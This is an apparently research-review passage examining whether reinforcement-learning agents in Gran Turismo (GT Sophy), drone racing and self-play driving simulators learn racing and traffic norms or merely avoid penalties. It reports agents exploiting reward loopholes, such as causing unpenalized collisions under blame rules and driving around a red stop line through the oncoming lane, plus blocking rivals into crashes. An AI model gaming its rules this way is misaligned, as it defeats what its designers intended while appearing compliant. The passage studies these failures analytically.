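Between the events, the team enlarged the network, adjusted the reward and improved the group of practice opponents. It also replaced separate policies for driving alone and in traffic with a single policy, according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World Class AI into a World Champion*. Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo* quotes Peter Wurman, who led the project, telling reporters that the team had underestimated how hard sportsmanship would be. It also describes a clip in which GT Sophy brakes far too late for a chicane,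 a tight sequence of bends, and hits two rivals.

The start at Sarthe remained a problem. The cars accelerate together from a standstill and reach the first chicane as a group. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through it fairly smoothly, but races with human drivers always involved a good deal of bumping. The engineers tried many versions of the reward to find an agent that started acceptably without losing too many places. In October they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in first place collided with a human driver in the chicane, slid off the track and fell to last, though it still won the race.

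People had a large part in choosing which agents competed. The team saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time spent off the track. A committee then reviewed test results and videos and chose the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Polyphony Digital's test drivers raced against the finalists, and their opinions counted in the final decision. GT Sophy's reward didn't include stewards' decisions, so the agent never learned from them. The stewards' norm influenced it through the people who adjusted its reward and rejected its rougher versions.

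### Did GT Sophy learn sportsmanship?

According to the title of Sony AI's 2022 account, the agent learned sportsmanship, and in the 2026 retrospective Wurman calls it the first real AI "that we could call a good sport". This is a reasonable description of how it raced in October 2021. However, most of the evidence favours the simpler explanation that it had learned to avoid a penalty, not that it had learned a norm.

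Wurman and colleagues trained new agents without the penalties and found a clear effect. They did not resume training the finished GT Sophy without them. If they had, and it had kept racing cleanly for a long time, this would have suggested that its restraint had become a habit, though not necessarily a norm.

The blame rules are the closest case to one where an agent could gain by force without being punished. They left some collisions unpenalized, and the agents learned to cause them. Those agents differed from the October version, but they came from the same project and had much the same reasons to overtake. If racing had taught them that ramming was wrong, a gap in the penalty rules should not have led them to cause collisions.

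The finished GT Sophy never had such a gap to exploit, because the game registered every contact. Its inputs covered its own car, the track and nearby cars, but not the stewards, so it couldn't behave better only when someone was watching. None of the three collision penalties covers pressure without contact, such as crowding a rival towards the edge of the track until the rival has to brake. GT Sophy learned to block and to disrupt the slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind a car. Racing rules allow these tactics within limits, but Wurman and colleagues don't report how close to those limits it drove.

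Wurman and colleagues write that GT Sophy also didn't intentionally take advantage of human players' blind spots, because it had never practised against opponents who had any. It received equally good information about cars behind and in front, whereas human players have to use mirrors or look around. An agent trained against drivers with a limited view might well learn to attack from where they can't see.

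GT Sophy finished races against human drivers with few penalties, so it had not merely learned conventions that work only with its own copies. The bumping at the start in Sarthe suggests that such conventions did play some part. Copies of one policy can get through a crowded chicane because each drives in a way the others have learned to handle, and human drivers disrupt that pattern. None of the published tests compared how GT Sophy treated timid and assertive rivals. The engineers had suitable opponents for such a test, including the early agents that gave way to everyone. If GT Sophy crowded those agents more than it crowded rivals that held their line, it would be exploiting their tolerance.

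There is little evidence that Sophy's restraint would transfer to new settings or higher stakes. The engineers configured the training for each track, and Sarthe required an extra penalty. Sarthe counted double in the organizers' scoring but not in the agent's rewards, so the agent had no extra incentive to ram there. A better test would be to train agents with increasingly large rewards for passing and see when they begin to ram. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a related method in *Gran Turismo 7*. It controls how aggressive or timid an agent is by adjusting the weights of just two rewards, one for overtaking and one that penalizes collisions by the square of the difference in velocity. If aggression depends on the balance between the two, the agent avoids contact only when the expected penalty outweighs the gain from passing.

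GT Sophy controlled only the steering, throttle and brakes, so it could not report a foul or sanction another driver. When the car ahead was about to slow down for a penalty, GT Sophy still fought to pass it, whereas a human driver might have waited for an easy pass. The agent could race under the stewards' rules, but it showed no sign of understanding how those rules applied to others.

### Rules as formulas

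Researchers have since tried to write parts of racing etiquette as exact rules. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies a slower car, the defender, trying to keep a faster car, the attacker, behind it. The paper defines blocking as being ahead of the attacker with the two cars overlapping sideways. Under the *one-motion rule*, the defender may block once, but if the attacker gets clear, the defender may not move across and block again. Under the *enough-space rule*, the defender may not cut across in front of a faster attacker that is trying to pass along the edge of the track.

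The cars did not learn from experience. A planning program searched through possible moves over the next six seconds and chose the best ones. The defender's score was

1.1 × own progress − attacker's progress − 15 × (1 if it broke the rule, otherwise 0)

Huang and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of what the two drivers knew. With the one-motion rule on a straight, the results were:

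| Who takes the rule into account | Violation rate | Attacker's average lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.04 | −2.10 m |
| Both | 0.00 | 4.27 m |
| Attacker only | 0.94 | −2.10 m |
| Defender only | 0.00 | −2.10 m |

When neither driver knew the rule against blocking twice, the defender rarely broke it. The attacker assumed that the defender would block every attempt, so it usually stayed behind, and the defender had no reason to block twice. When the attacker knew the rule and tried again after the first block, a defender that didn't know the rule broke it almost every time. A driver can therefore have a clean record because no one has pressured it, not because it has learned restraint.

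Huang and colleagues present the rule as a guarantee, but the planner enforces it only through a large penalty in the defender's score, so whether it holds depends on the numbers the designers chose. In their main example, the attacker drives at up to 12 m/s and the defender at up to 10 m/s, so the attacker can gain at most 12 metres over six seconds. If the score counts progress in metres, a second block can save the defender at most about 12 points, less than the penalty of 15. Over ten seconds, the attacker could gain 20 metres, and the same penalty might no longer be enough.

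### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a language model to write the reward function instead of writing it by hand. They asked for an agent that would win races while following standard racing rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions as code, and the system trained agents with five of them. A second model compared the agents using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the top-ranked agent. The first model then revised the reward. After four rounds, the researchers trained final agents with the best reward.

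All the reward functions discouraged collisions, even though the instruction did not mention them. To judge sportsmanship, Ma and colleagues measured how long an agent was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents for comparison and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among those five. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

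The researchers ran the full system ten times. All ten final agents stayed within the limits, and three had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of humans, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits. Small details of the reward also mattered. In one case, the researchers adjusted the weights of a weak reward function until it agreed almost perfectly with a successful one, but the resulting agent finished in better positions and collided more.

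Contact time is easy to measure, but it is a crude substitute for a steward's judgement. A gentle rub lasting one second counts ten times as much as a tenth-of-a-second hit that spins a rival. The measure also doesn't account for blame or detect blocking and crowding. Ma and colleagues kept only the middle half of the races by performance, so their results may omit some of the worst incidents. The opponents were the game's built-in cars, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would treat people.

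The version of GT Sophy that Ma and colleagues used for comparison again had a penalty that depends on fault. If the agent is at fault under its rule, it loses points based on the square of the difference in velocity. The engineers also kept the small constant penalty for any collision, which had closed the loopholes in 2021.

GT Sophy is now a permanent part of *Gran Turismo 7*, where it races beginners as well as experts. In a retrospective covering versions up to 3.0, released in December 2025, Sony AI says it trained the agent for more sportsmanship but gives no figures on collisions or penalties. Comparing how often the agent makes contact with hesitant players and with players who hold their line would provide the missing test of whether it exploits tolerance.

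## Drone racing: restraint when a collision costs both sides

Cars in *Gran Turismo* keep driving after they touch, so a racing agent can gain a place by ramming. Small racing drones usually fall when they collide, and both lose the race. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained drones under this condition at the University of Zurich, as described in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They conclude that racing against varied opponents taught the drones to fly safely around others.

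### The drones, the course and the reward

Each drone has four propellers, weighs 220 grams and can produce 6.5 times its weight in thrust. A race is three laps of an indoor course about 75 metres long, with seven gates 1.5 metres wide. The drones reach 22 m/s (about 80 km/h). The agents learn entirely in simulation and then fly the real drones without further training. Motion-capture cameras provide each agent with its own position and the position and speed of every opponent.

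An agent chooses an action 50 times per second. At each step it earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate, and it loses a little for rotating quickly. It also gets a small bonus for its place, which in a four-drone race is 0.01 points for the leader and 0.0025 for the drone in last place. Finally, the reward includes a proximity term, which subtracts

(0.01 × v + 1) × exp(−7 × (d − 0.1)/0.1)

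where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the nearest opponent in metres. The term applies only within 0.2 metres, and a distance of 0.1 metres counts as a collision. At 20 m/s, the drone loses about 0.001 points per step at the outer edge of this zone, 0.04 points at 15 centimetres and 1.2 points just before contact.

An agent that hits an opponent loses 1 point, plus a small amount that rises with its speed. The collision also ends the race for both drones 90% of the time. In the other 10%, chosen at random, the simulator lets both fly on because real drones sometimes survive a light touch.

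### Speed against survival

Geles and colleagues compared five ways of training. Some agents learned alone and had no information about opponents. In "independent" training, four agents learned together in the same races. Self-play agents raced their own earlier versions. League agents also raced their earlier versions three quarters of the time, and otherwise raced opponents from a fixed pool of 20 agents. Four of those had trained alone, and 16 were saved from a group that had trained together. The fifth method was league training with one network component removed, which lets the agent handle any number of opponents in any order.

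The researchers took four agents from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four from this pool, and ran every line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. In the table, completion is the average share of the three-lap race that a drone flew before crashing.

| Training | Average lap in the 64,000 mixed races | Completion in the mixed races | Completion against three copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
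| Alone | 4.93 s | Fewer than half of races finished | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent | 5.02 s | Better than alone, worse than self-play | About 60% |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% | About 90% |
| League | 4.96 s | Highest of the five | About 90% |

League agents flew only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than agents trained alone and crashed far less. Most crashes were collisions with opponents, except for the league variant without the extra component, which hit gates more often than it hit other drones.

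The claim that league training cut collisions by half comes from separate races among identical copies, with one to eight drones on the course. Averaged over these races, league agents crashed 23.30% of the time and agents trained alone 77.99%. That is a drop of about 70%, so "half" understates the reduction. But the comparison also puts agents trained alone at a disadvantage, because identical copies that can't see each other all choose the same line through the first gate and could hardly avoid colliding.

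The mixed races are a fairer test, but they too may have favoured the league agents, which had practised against agents trained by two of the other methods. The comparison of practice opponents for GT Sophy had the same weakness.

Agents trained alone still took the largest share of first places in the mixed races. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only winning counts, these agents may be the better choice despite their crashes. Part of their advantage is speed, since gaining 0.03 seconds per lap adds up to a lead of more than a metre over a race. They also never give way. When one of them and a league agent head for the same gap, only the league agent can move aside, and if it does, it loses ground to a drone that has not detected it. The agent trained alone cannot distinguish a tolerant opponent from any other, so it isn't exploiting tolerance in the sense defined earlier. But selecting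 agents purely by wins would still favour those that ignore their opponents.

Many drone competitions reward speed alone. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a Dutch drone that won the autonomous racing league in Abu Dhabi in 2025 and posted faster times than three human former champions. Geles and colleagues count MonoRace among the systems that optimise only for lap time.

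### When the partners change

The four agents that learned together almost never collided with one another. Each had settled on a different racing line, compatible with the others. When the researchers raced each agent against copies of itself, completion dropped to about 60%, because four copies of one agent all head for the same line.

One would expect this from a convention. In both kinds of race, the agents could see their opponents and had the same reasons to avoid a crash. They had stayed apart mostly through an arrangement among four particular agents. Once each had its own line, they rarely came close to each other, so they got little practice during training at avoiding collisions any other way.

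They had still learned some general caution, since copies of agents trained alone did much worse. Racing copies is also an especially severe test of a convention because every drone has the same habit, whereas partners from a different training run would sometimes fly compatible lines. But the independently trained agents also crashed more than self-play and league agents in the mixed races, so the problem was not limited to copies.

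Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, found a similar problem with two drones that had trained only against each other. They raced one of them three times against a drone trained with a different reward, which flew badly and lost to every other drone it raced. The first drone still crashed in all three races, twice when it already had a clear lead.

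Racing copies of themselves was close to what the self-play agents in Zurich had done in training, so their 90% completion rate in those races is not evidence of general caution. Their rate of about 80% in the mixed races is more informative. The league agents did better still, and their advantage over self-play grew with more than four drones on the course. With eight drones, twice the number in training, the league agents' completion rate fell to 56%. League training therefore produced avoidance that works with many kinds of partner, though less well on crowded courses. This is evidence against convention as the main explanation for the league agents' avoidance, but it doesn't show whether they learned a norm or were responding to the consequences of crashing.

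### Racing a human champion

Geles and colleagues also raced the league agent on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion.

| Race | League agent: flights | League agent: completion | Schaepper: flights | Schaepper: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against the clock | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| One against one | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53.33% |
| Three agents against Schaepper | 12 | 91.67% | 4 | 58.33% |

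In the five duels, Schaepper passed 56 of a possible 105 gates. He usually failed by hitting a gate or losing control while trying to catch up, and he touched an agent in mid-air only once. Geles and colleagues conclude that competition makes human pilots take more risks, while the agents keep the same safety margins whether ahead or behind.

Five duels are far too few to establish how safe the agent is. An agent that crashed in 45% of its races would still get through five in a row without a crash about one time in twenty. One pilot also can't represent human pilots in general, and Schaepper already had experience with this laboratory's drones. According to the University of Zurich, he was one of three champions who raced against its earlier drone, Swift, in June 2022, on a course that also had seven gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld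 and colleagues, 2023) describes those races.

The two sides also flew under different conditions. Schaepper saw the course through a camera on his drone, while the agents received exact positions for every drone, including those behind them. The agents started from a hover, and he preferred to take off from a podium. Once he was up to speed, he was nearly as fast as the agent, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds against 5.10. From a standing start, his best first lap was more than a second slower. He therefore tended to spend the race chasing, and he told the researchers that falling behind early pushes pilots into riskier lines. The agents nearly always finished ahead of him, so the races provide little evidence of how they fly when they are losing to a human.

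### Why the drones kept apart

Geles and colleagues credit the interaction itself for the agents' safe behaviour, which they write was learned through self-play "without explicit safety constraints". This is true only in the narrow sense that nothing forbids the agents from coming close to each other. The reward still penalizes close approaches and collisions, and a crash usually ends the race.

These incentives differ greatly in size. Along straight lines between the gates, a lap is about 66 metres, so a drone that flies it in five seconds earns roughly 0.27 points per step. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.985 per step, which makes the rest of a long race worth about

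0.27 / (1 − 0.985) = 18 points

A drone that crashes mid-race loses these 18 points. The collision penalty takes away about 1.2 more at 20 m/s. The proximity term is even smaller until the drones are almost touching, and drones approaching each other fast cover the last 10 centimetres in a few steps.

The place bonus is very small compared with this loss. Moving up one place in a four-drone race earns 0.0025 points per step, or about 0.17 points in total after discounting. Even a move that is certain to gain a place is not worthwhile if it adds more than about one percentage point to the risk of a crash, unless it also lets the drone fly faster. An agent with this reward has almost no reason to fly differently when it is behind. Schaepper was trying to win, whereas the agent may have kept steady safety margins because gaining a place added so little to its reward.

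Self-preservation is therefore the simplest explanation of why the agents avoided contact. It also fits what Geles and colleagues found when they examined the critic, a network that predicts future reward during training. The critic predicted lower reward near opponents and in their path. The agents had learned to anticipate collisions, but the predictions would look the same for an agent optimized only for its own remaining points.

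Incentives alone can't explain the differences between the training methods, however. Independently trained agents had as much to lose in a crash as league agents, but they crashed far more with new partners. The reward gave the league agents a reason to avoid others, and interacting with varied opponents seems to have taught them how.

Geles and colleagues varied one coefficient (the 0.01 above) from 0 to 1. Lower values made the agents faster and more likely to crash, but completion stayed between about 80% and 95%. They describe the coefficient as controlling the proximity penalty, but in the formula it multiplies only the drone's speed. Setting it to 0 leaves the rest of the proximity term in place, along with the fixed 1-point penalty for a collision. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agents would fly without the proximity term, and it doesn't remove their own incentive to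 avoid crashing.

To separate these causes, researchers could train a league without either penalty and compare its crash rate. They could also give one drone a protective cage, so that it survived collisions that downed its rivals, and make each place in the race worth more. If the caged agent began knocking rivals out of the air, its earlier restraint had depended on its own fragility.

### Hurting a rival without crashing

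Pasumarti and colleagues' experiment comes closer to these conditions because its drones earned much more when they were ahead. An agent got 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 5 otherwise, plus 50 for completing a lap in the lead. On a course with six gates, the leader could earn 110 points per lap and the other drone 30. An agent lost 2 points for a crash that ended the race, along with anything it might have earned later, and 0.1 points per step for other contact.

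These agents did adjust their flying to the competition. In simulation, one averaged 5.9 m/s against an active opponent and reached 8.3 m/s at the last gate. After its opponent had crashed, it averaged 5.3 m/s and went through that gate at 5.4 m/s. With the lead guaranteed, it had less to gain from taking risks. This supports the view that the Zurich agents' steadiness came from their reward, although the two studies also differed in their drones, courses and training.

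The agents also learned to block. In a race with real drones, the drone slightly ahead took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. The blocking drone could cause this crash without touching anything itself, so neither its own safety nor a contact penalty discouraged the move. Pasumarti and colleagues illustrate only one such incident and don't report how often blocking led to a crash.

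The Zurich drones could also do this with the air they push downwards, because the turbulence can disturb a drone flying below. Geles and colleagues included this effect in their simulator and tested how agents responded when another drone flew half a metre above them. Agents that had trained with the effect sped up to get out of the disturbed air. The researchers did not test whether an agent would deliberately fly above a rival to slow it down. The proximity term doesn't apply at half a metre, so an agent that had learned the move could work would be giving up an advantage that carried no penalty if it held back.

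## Self-play driving: which traffic rules appear without being rewarded

Drivers on an ordinary road share more interests than racing drivers do, because most of them only need to get past each other without crashing. Lanes, signals and right of way help nearly everyone, and several groups have tested whether simulated drivers learn to follow such rules without being rewarded for it.

### Speed, safe arrival and seven road behaviours

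Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly. A car gained 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road, which also ended its trip. Both cars in a collision lost the same amount, whoever caused it. A small penalty discouraged jerky driving, and another discouraged delay. At each step, the delay penalty was

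(1/T) × (distance left / distance at the start)

where T is the number of steps in an episode. A car that waited for a tenth of the episode would lose at most 0.1 points, while a crash would turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a crash by more than about five percentage points.

Pal and colleagues describe seven behaviours that resemble human road rules, although the reward didn't cover lanes, signals or right of way. The cars stopped at traffic signals, kept to lanes, let the first car to arrive at a junction leave first, signalled to each other, formed a fast lane on highways, kept a safe distance and slowed down for pedestrians at a crosswalk. The conditions that mattered most were poor perception and dense traffic.

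Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object along a set of rays. The researchers randomly deleted a share of the rays at every step, and the cars obeyed signals more often as their perception got worse. A car that can see gaps in the crossing traffic may be able to cross safely on red, but one that might miss an approaching vehicle has more use for the signal, which indicates what unseen vehicles are likely to do. The cars also kept to lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of the rays were missing, but with three quarters missing they learned poorly.

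Traffic density affects which rules appear because a car alone at a junction has no reason to stop. When there were few cars, the agents drove around the middle of the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with eight cars they formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road and obeyed the signals. Obeying a signal is also a convention, because the signal is only informative if other cars respond to it.

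The meaning of the signal was arbitrary too. The cars received it as one of three numbers, and the researchers had to watch each trained policy to learn which number it treated as red. Two policies trained separately could therefore treat the same number differently, one as "stop" and the other as "go", and might crash if they met. On the simulated highway, the faster cars moved to the right, whereas human drivers in countries that drive on the right usually overtake on the left.

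Some of the evidence for these behaviours is weaker than the figures suggest. At a junction copied from a real map, the first car to arrive also left first about 85% of the time. But cars that ignored each other would often leave in order of arrival too. The cars kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for recorded human drivers. The required distance was

Δs² / (2a)

where Δs is the difference in speed between the two cars and a is the strongest possible braking. If both cars travel at the same speed, the required distance is zero, so even a car driving inches behind another would pass the test.

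### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to driving on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, built at Apple, runs tens of thousands of small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, takes less than ten days on a single eight-GPU machine and uses no recordings of human driving.

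Gigaflow's reward included more road rules than the reward in the 2020 experiment. Agents earned points for reaching their goals and for staying centred in and aligned with their lane. They lost points for collisions, harsh acceleration and, according to the main text, running red lights or stop signs. The lane reward covered driving on the correct side of the road, so this rule did not emerge on its own.

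The reward did not specify how drivers should take turns when lanes merge. In one test, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, only those closest to the open lane got through, and after about 90 million km every car merged reliably. The published results show whether each car got through but not how long it waited, so we can't tell from them whether the cars shared the open lane fairly.

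Each agent had its own random weights for the parts of the reward, so one might lose many points for running a red light and another almost none. The network received an agent's own weights as input, but not those of other agents. It learned a range of driving styles. Some agents drove cautiously, some tended to run red lights, and a small number would drive against the traffic.

Because the network takes these reward weights as an input, researchers can in effect remove a penalty without retraining the network. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the weight for red lights, the trained policy became more likely to run them to reach its other goals. An agent that responds to a penalty would behave this way, and the result is not surprising, since training had rewarded the network for running red lights when the weight was low and there was something to gain.

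The Gigaflow policy outperformed specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Simple car-following programs controlled the other vehicles in Waymax, along paths that human drivers had taken. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to the policy, although the abstract says that it drove "amidst human drivers".

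In a longer test, the simulated traffic averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with the roughly 829,000 km per police-reported crash that the researchers cite for human drivers in the United States. But every driver in this simulation used the same network, with its reward weights set to prioritise safety. As with the Zurich racing drones, having few collisions with familiar partners is weak evidence that the agents would be safe around unfamiliar ones.

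### Careful and careless drivers in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system at the University of Tartu, aiming to eventually run it on a real car in the city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode took place in a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles, most of them moving, along with stationary cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and studied one of them, a Transformer, more closely.

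As in Gigaflow, the drivers had different random penalties. For hitting another vehicle at a speed of v metres per second, a driver lost

C × (1 + 0.1v)

points, where C was a random number between 0 and 1. Reaching a waypoint on its route earned the driver 0.25 points. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 1 would lose 2 points in a collision, as much as it earned from eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.05 would lose only 0.1 points, less than half a waypoint. A collision also ended the trip for drivers with C of at least 0.5, while those with a lower C could drive on and keep earning points.

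Drivers with low collision penalties crashed far more often. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a driver with a penalty C below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. Pairs in which both drivers were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs and 8% of collisions. All the drivers used the same network and learned from the same pool of experience, but this did not make them careful when their own penalty was low.

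Similarly, drivers with a low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty weight above 0.25 made no further difference. A moderate penalty may already outweigh the small gain from cutting a corner.

When one driver in a pair was careless, the other driver's penalty made little difference to the number of collisions. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a crash. Their collision counts don't show whether careless drivers exploited careful ones. A driver couldn't see another's penalty and could only infer it from how the other car moved. To test for exploitation, the researchers could check whether careless drivers reach their destinations sooner when the drivers around them are careful.

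### A rule's purpose and its form

The Tartu agents were not penalized for crossing a stop line without stopping. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated every stop line as a yield line, because yield signs are much more common in Tartu. They wanted a car to stop only if it had to give way, but they did not reward yielding either.

They then tested the agents on CARLA, a benchmark that does penalize running stop signs. They set all the reward weights to their maximum, so these were the most careful drivers the network could produce. On one set of routes, the Transformer hit other vehicles no more often than Gigaflow did but broke far more traffic rules.

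| Result on the CARLA test routes | Tartu Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score, out of 100 | 29 | 93 |
| Rate of collisions with vehicles | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rate of stop-sign violations | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Rate of red-light violations | 2.20 | 0.01 |

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or the car had no need to give way. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the stop sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. These are percentages of violations, so they don't measure how often the car was dangerous across all the stop signs it passed.

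The researchers also reviewed 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the car exploited a loophole: the stop line in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. The racing agents in *Gran Turismo* found a similar loophole in penalties based on blame.

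These cases show the difference between learning a rule's purpose and learning its form. The form of a stop sign is a full stop at the line, whether or not anyone is coming, and its main purpose is to prevent collisions at the junction. A red light has much the same purpose, but its form in the simulator was only a coloured line across one lane.

| What the car did | The rule's form | The rule's purpose |
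|---|---|---|
| Passed a stop sign with no one to give way to | Broken | Mostly served |
| Gave way before or after the stop sign | Broken | Mostly served |
| Failed to give way at a stop sign | Broken | Defeated |
| Drove around a red stop line in the oncoming lane | Kept, as the simulator defined it | Defeated |

The reward explains much of this pattern. At stop signs, the agents lost points only if they crashed, so they got better at avoiding crashes but did not learn to stop at the line. At red lights, they lost points for touching the line, so they learned not to touch it. Raising the red-light penalty would only make driving around the line more attractive. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

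A full stop also gives a driver time to look for traffic hidden behind a building or parked car. The Tartu agents did not need that time, because the simulator gave them the exact positions of the nearest 63 objects within 100 metres. In the 2020 experiment, signals were useful because perception was poor. Hiding some vehicles from the Tartu agents might therefore make them more likely to stop at the line. The researchers plan to add hidden objects and detection errors, because a real car will face both.

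Gigaflow trained with noisy and incomplete observations and almost never ran a stop sign. It is unclear whether the observations caused this, because Gigaflow may also have penalized running stop signs. Sisask and colleagues point out that the Gigaflow paper contradicts itself on whether it did.

### Who gives way

The Tartu researchers also tested whether the stop lines affected who gave way. They set up 63 scenarios in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The two cars would collide if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Under ordinary traffic rules, the car behind the stop line should always give way.

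When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenarios, where the car on the side road began to give way. The cars had found a way to settle who went first, but there was no sign that they used the stop lines to do it. They may have relied on small differences in position and speed.

This works when the same network drives both cars. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake in time. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agents relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. In CARLA, two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. Agents also got stuck when they tried to overtake with another car coming towards them, because both vehicles braked and then neither moved out of the way. These failures with unfamiliar partners suggest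 that the agents had learned a convention that works only when both drivers follow it.

When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the Transformer stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in front of the crosswalk 14% of the time, drove across behind the pedestrian 71% of the time, and drove across in front of the pedestrian 15% of the time. The researchers count the first two outcomes as yielding, for a total of 85%. Driving behind someone avoids a collision, but a car heading towards a real pedestrian might frighten them into stopping or stepping back.

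The simulated pedestrians could do neither, because they followed fixed paths. The agents therefore could not learn that pressing forward makes a pedestrian give way. If pedestrians could respond, the agents might learn this, and simulated crosswalks would be a good place to test whether drivers exploit tolerance. *SHRED* (2026) describes a system that trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, with separate rewards and ways of moving for each.

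### Left or right?

Self-play can produce a good traffic rule that differs from the one other drivers follow. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) demonstrated this with ten agents driving on a grid, each able to see only its immediate surroundings. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers had to increase the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck in a policy of never moving.

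When the training was repeated 20 times, the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. They earned high rewards with their training partners but lower rewards when placed among nine agents that drove on the other side.

Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if all the agents do the same, so the reward doesn't favor either side. Chance differences early in training can lead most agents to use one side. Once most drive on the right, an agent on the left crashes more often, and training moves it to the right too. More training therefore strengthens whichever convention the group has settled on, even if it is the wrong one for the place where the agents will be used.

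Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to add a few observations of how existing drivers behave. Each agent still learned from its reward through self-play, but it also tried to match the observed actions. In simplified form, agent i maximized

expected return + λ × Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that its policy takes the observed action a in situation s, the sum runs over its observations, and λ sets how much they count. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer training to the right convention.

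The twenty observations only had to indicate which of the possible conventions the existing drivers followed, because self-play could teach the rest of driving. They were far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved that in one class of games, starting from such observations can make the correct convention easier to reach and never makes it harder. In these games, the more closely one player follows a convention, the more closely its partner's best response follows it too.

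The method can also lead agents to a better convention that self-play misses. In the researchers' version of the stag hunt, an agent earned 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both agents earned 5 if they stepped on the stag together. No run of ordinary self-play produced joint hunting. An untrained partner rarely reaches the stag at the right moment, so both agents learn to collect plants before hunting can become worthwhile. Agents given a moderate number of observations of others hunting together often learned to do the same. Self-play among drivers could miss a restrained way of sharing the road for the same reason, if holding back helps only once others do it.

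The method assumes that existing drivers follow a stable pattern and that nobody gains by deviating from it. Driving on the right fits this assumption because a driver who switches sides alone is likely to crash. A custom of not cutting into a queue of cars doesn't fit, because cutting in saves time if the other drivers brake. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave such conflicts of interest to future work.

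Researchers have since used human data in a similar way in much more realistic simulators. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" driving conventions that don't work with people. They added 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play with a simple reward for reaching a goal safely. Comparable imitation methods use about 2,500 times as much human data. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large reference model to reward agents for driving like humans.

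Cornelisse and colleagues report that their agents coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data, which is evidence that the agents had learned human conventions. But a recorded driver doesn't brake when another car cuts in, so the test can't show whether the agents would take advantage of drivers who do.

### Pedestrians and cars in a scored game

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied people who could respond to each other. At Tsinghua University, 96 participants played 3,456 short games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained 50 points. A collision set the vehicle's score to −100 and the pedestrian's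 to −150.

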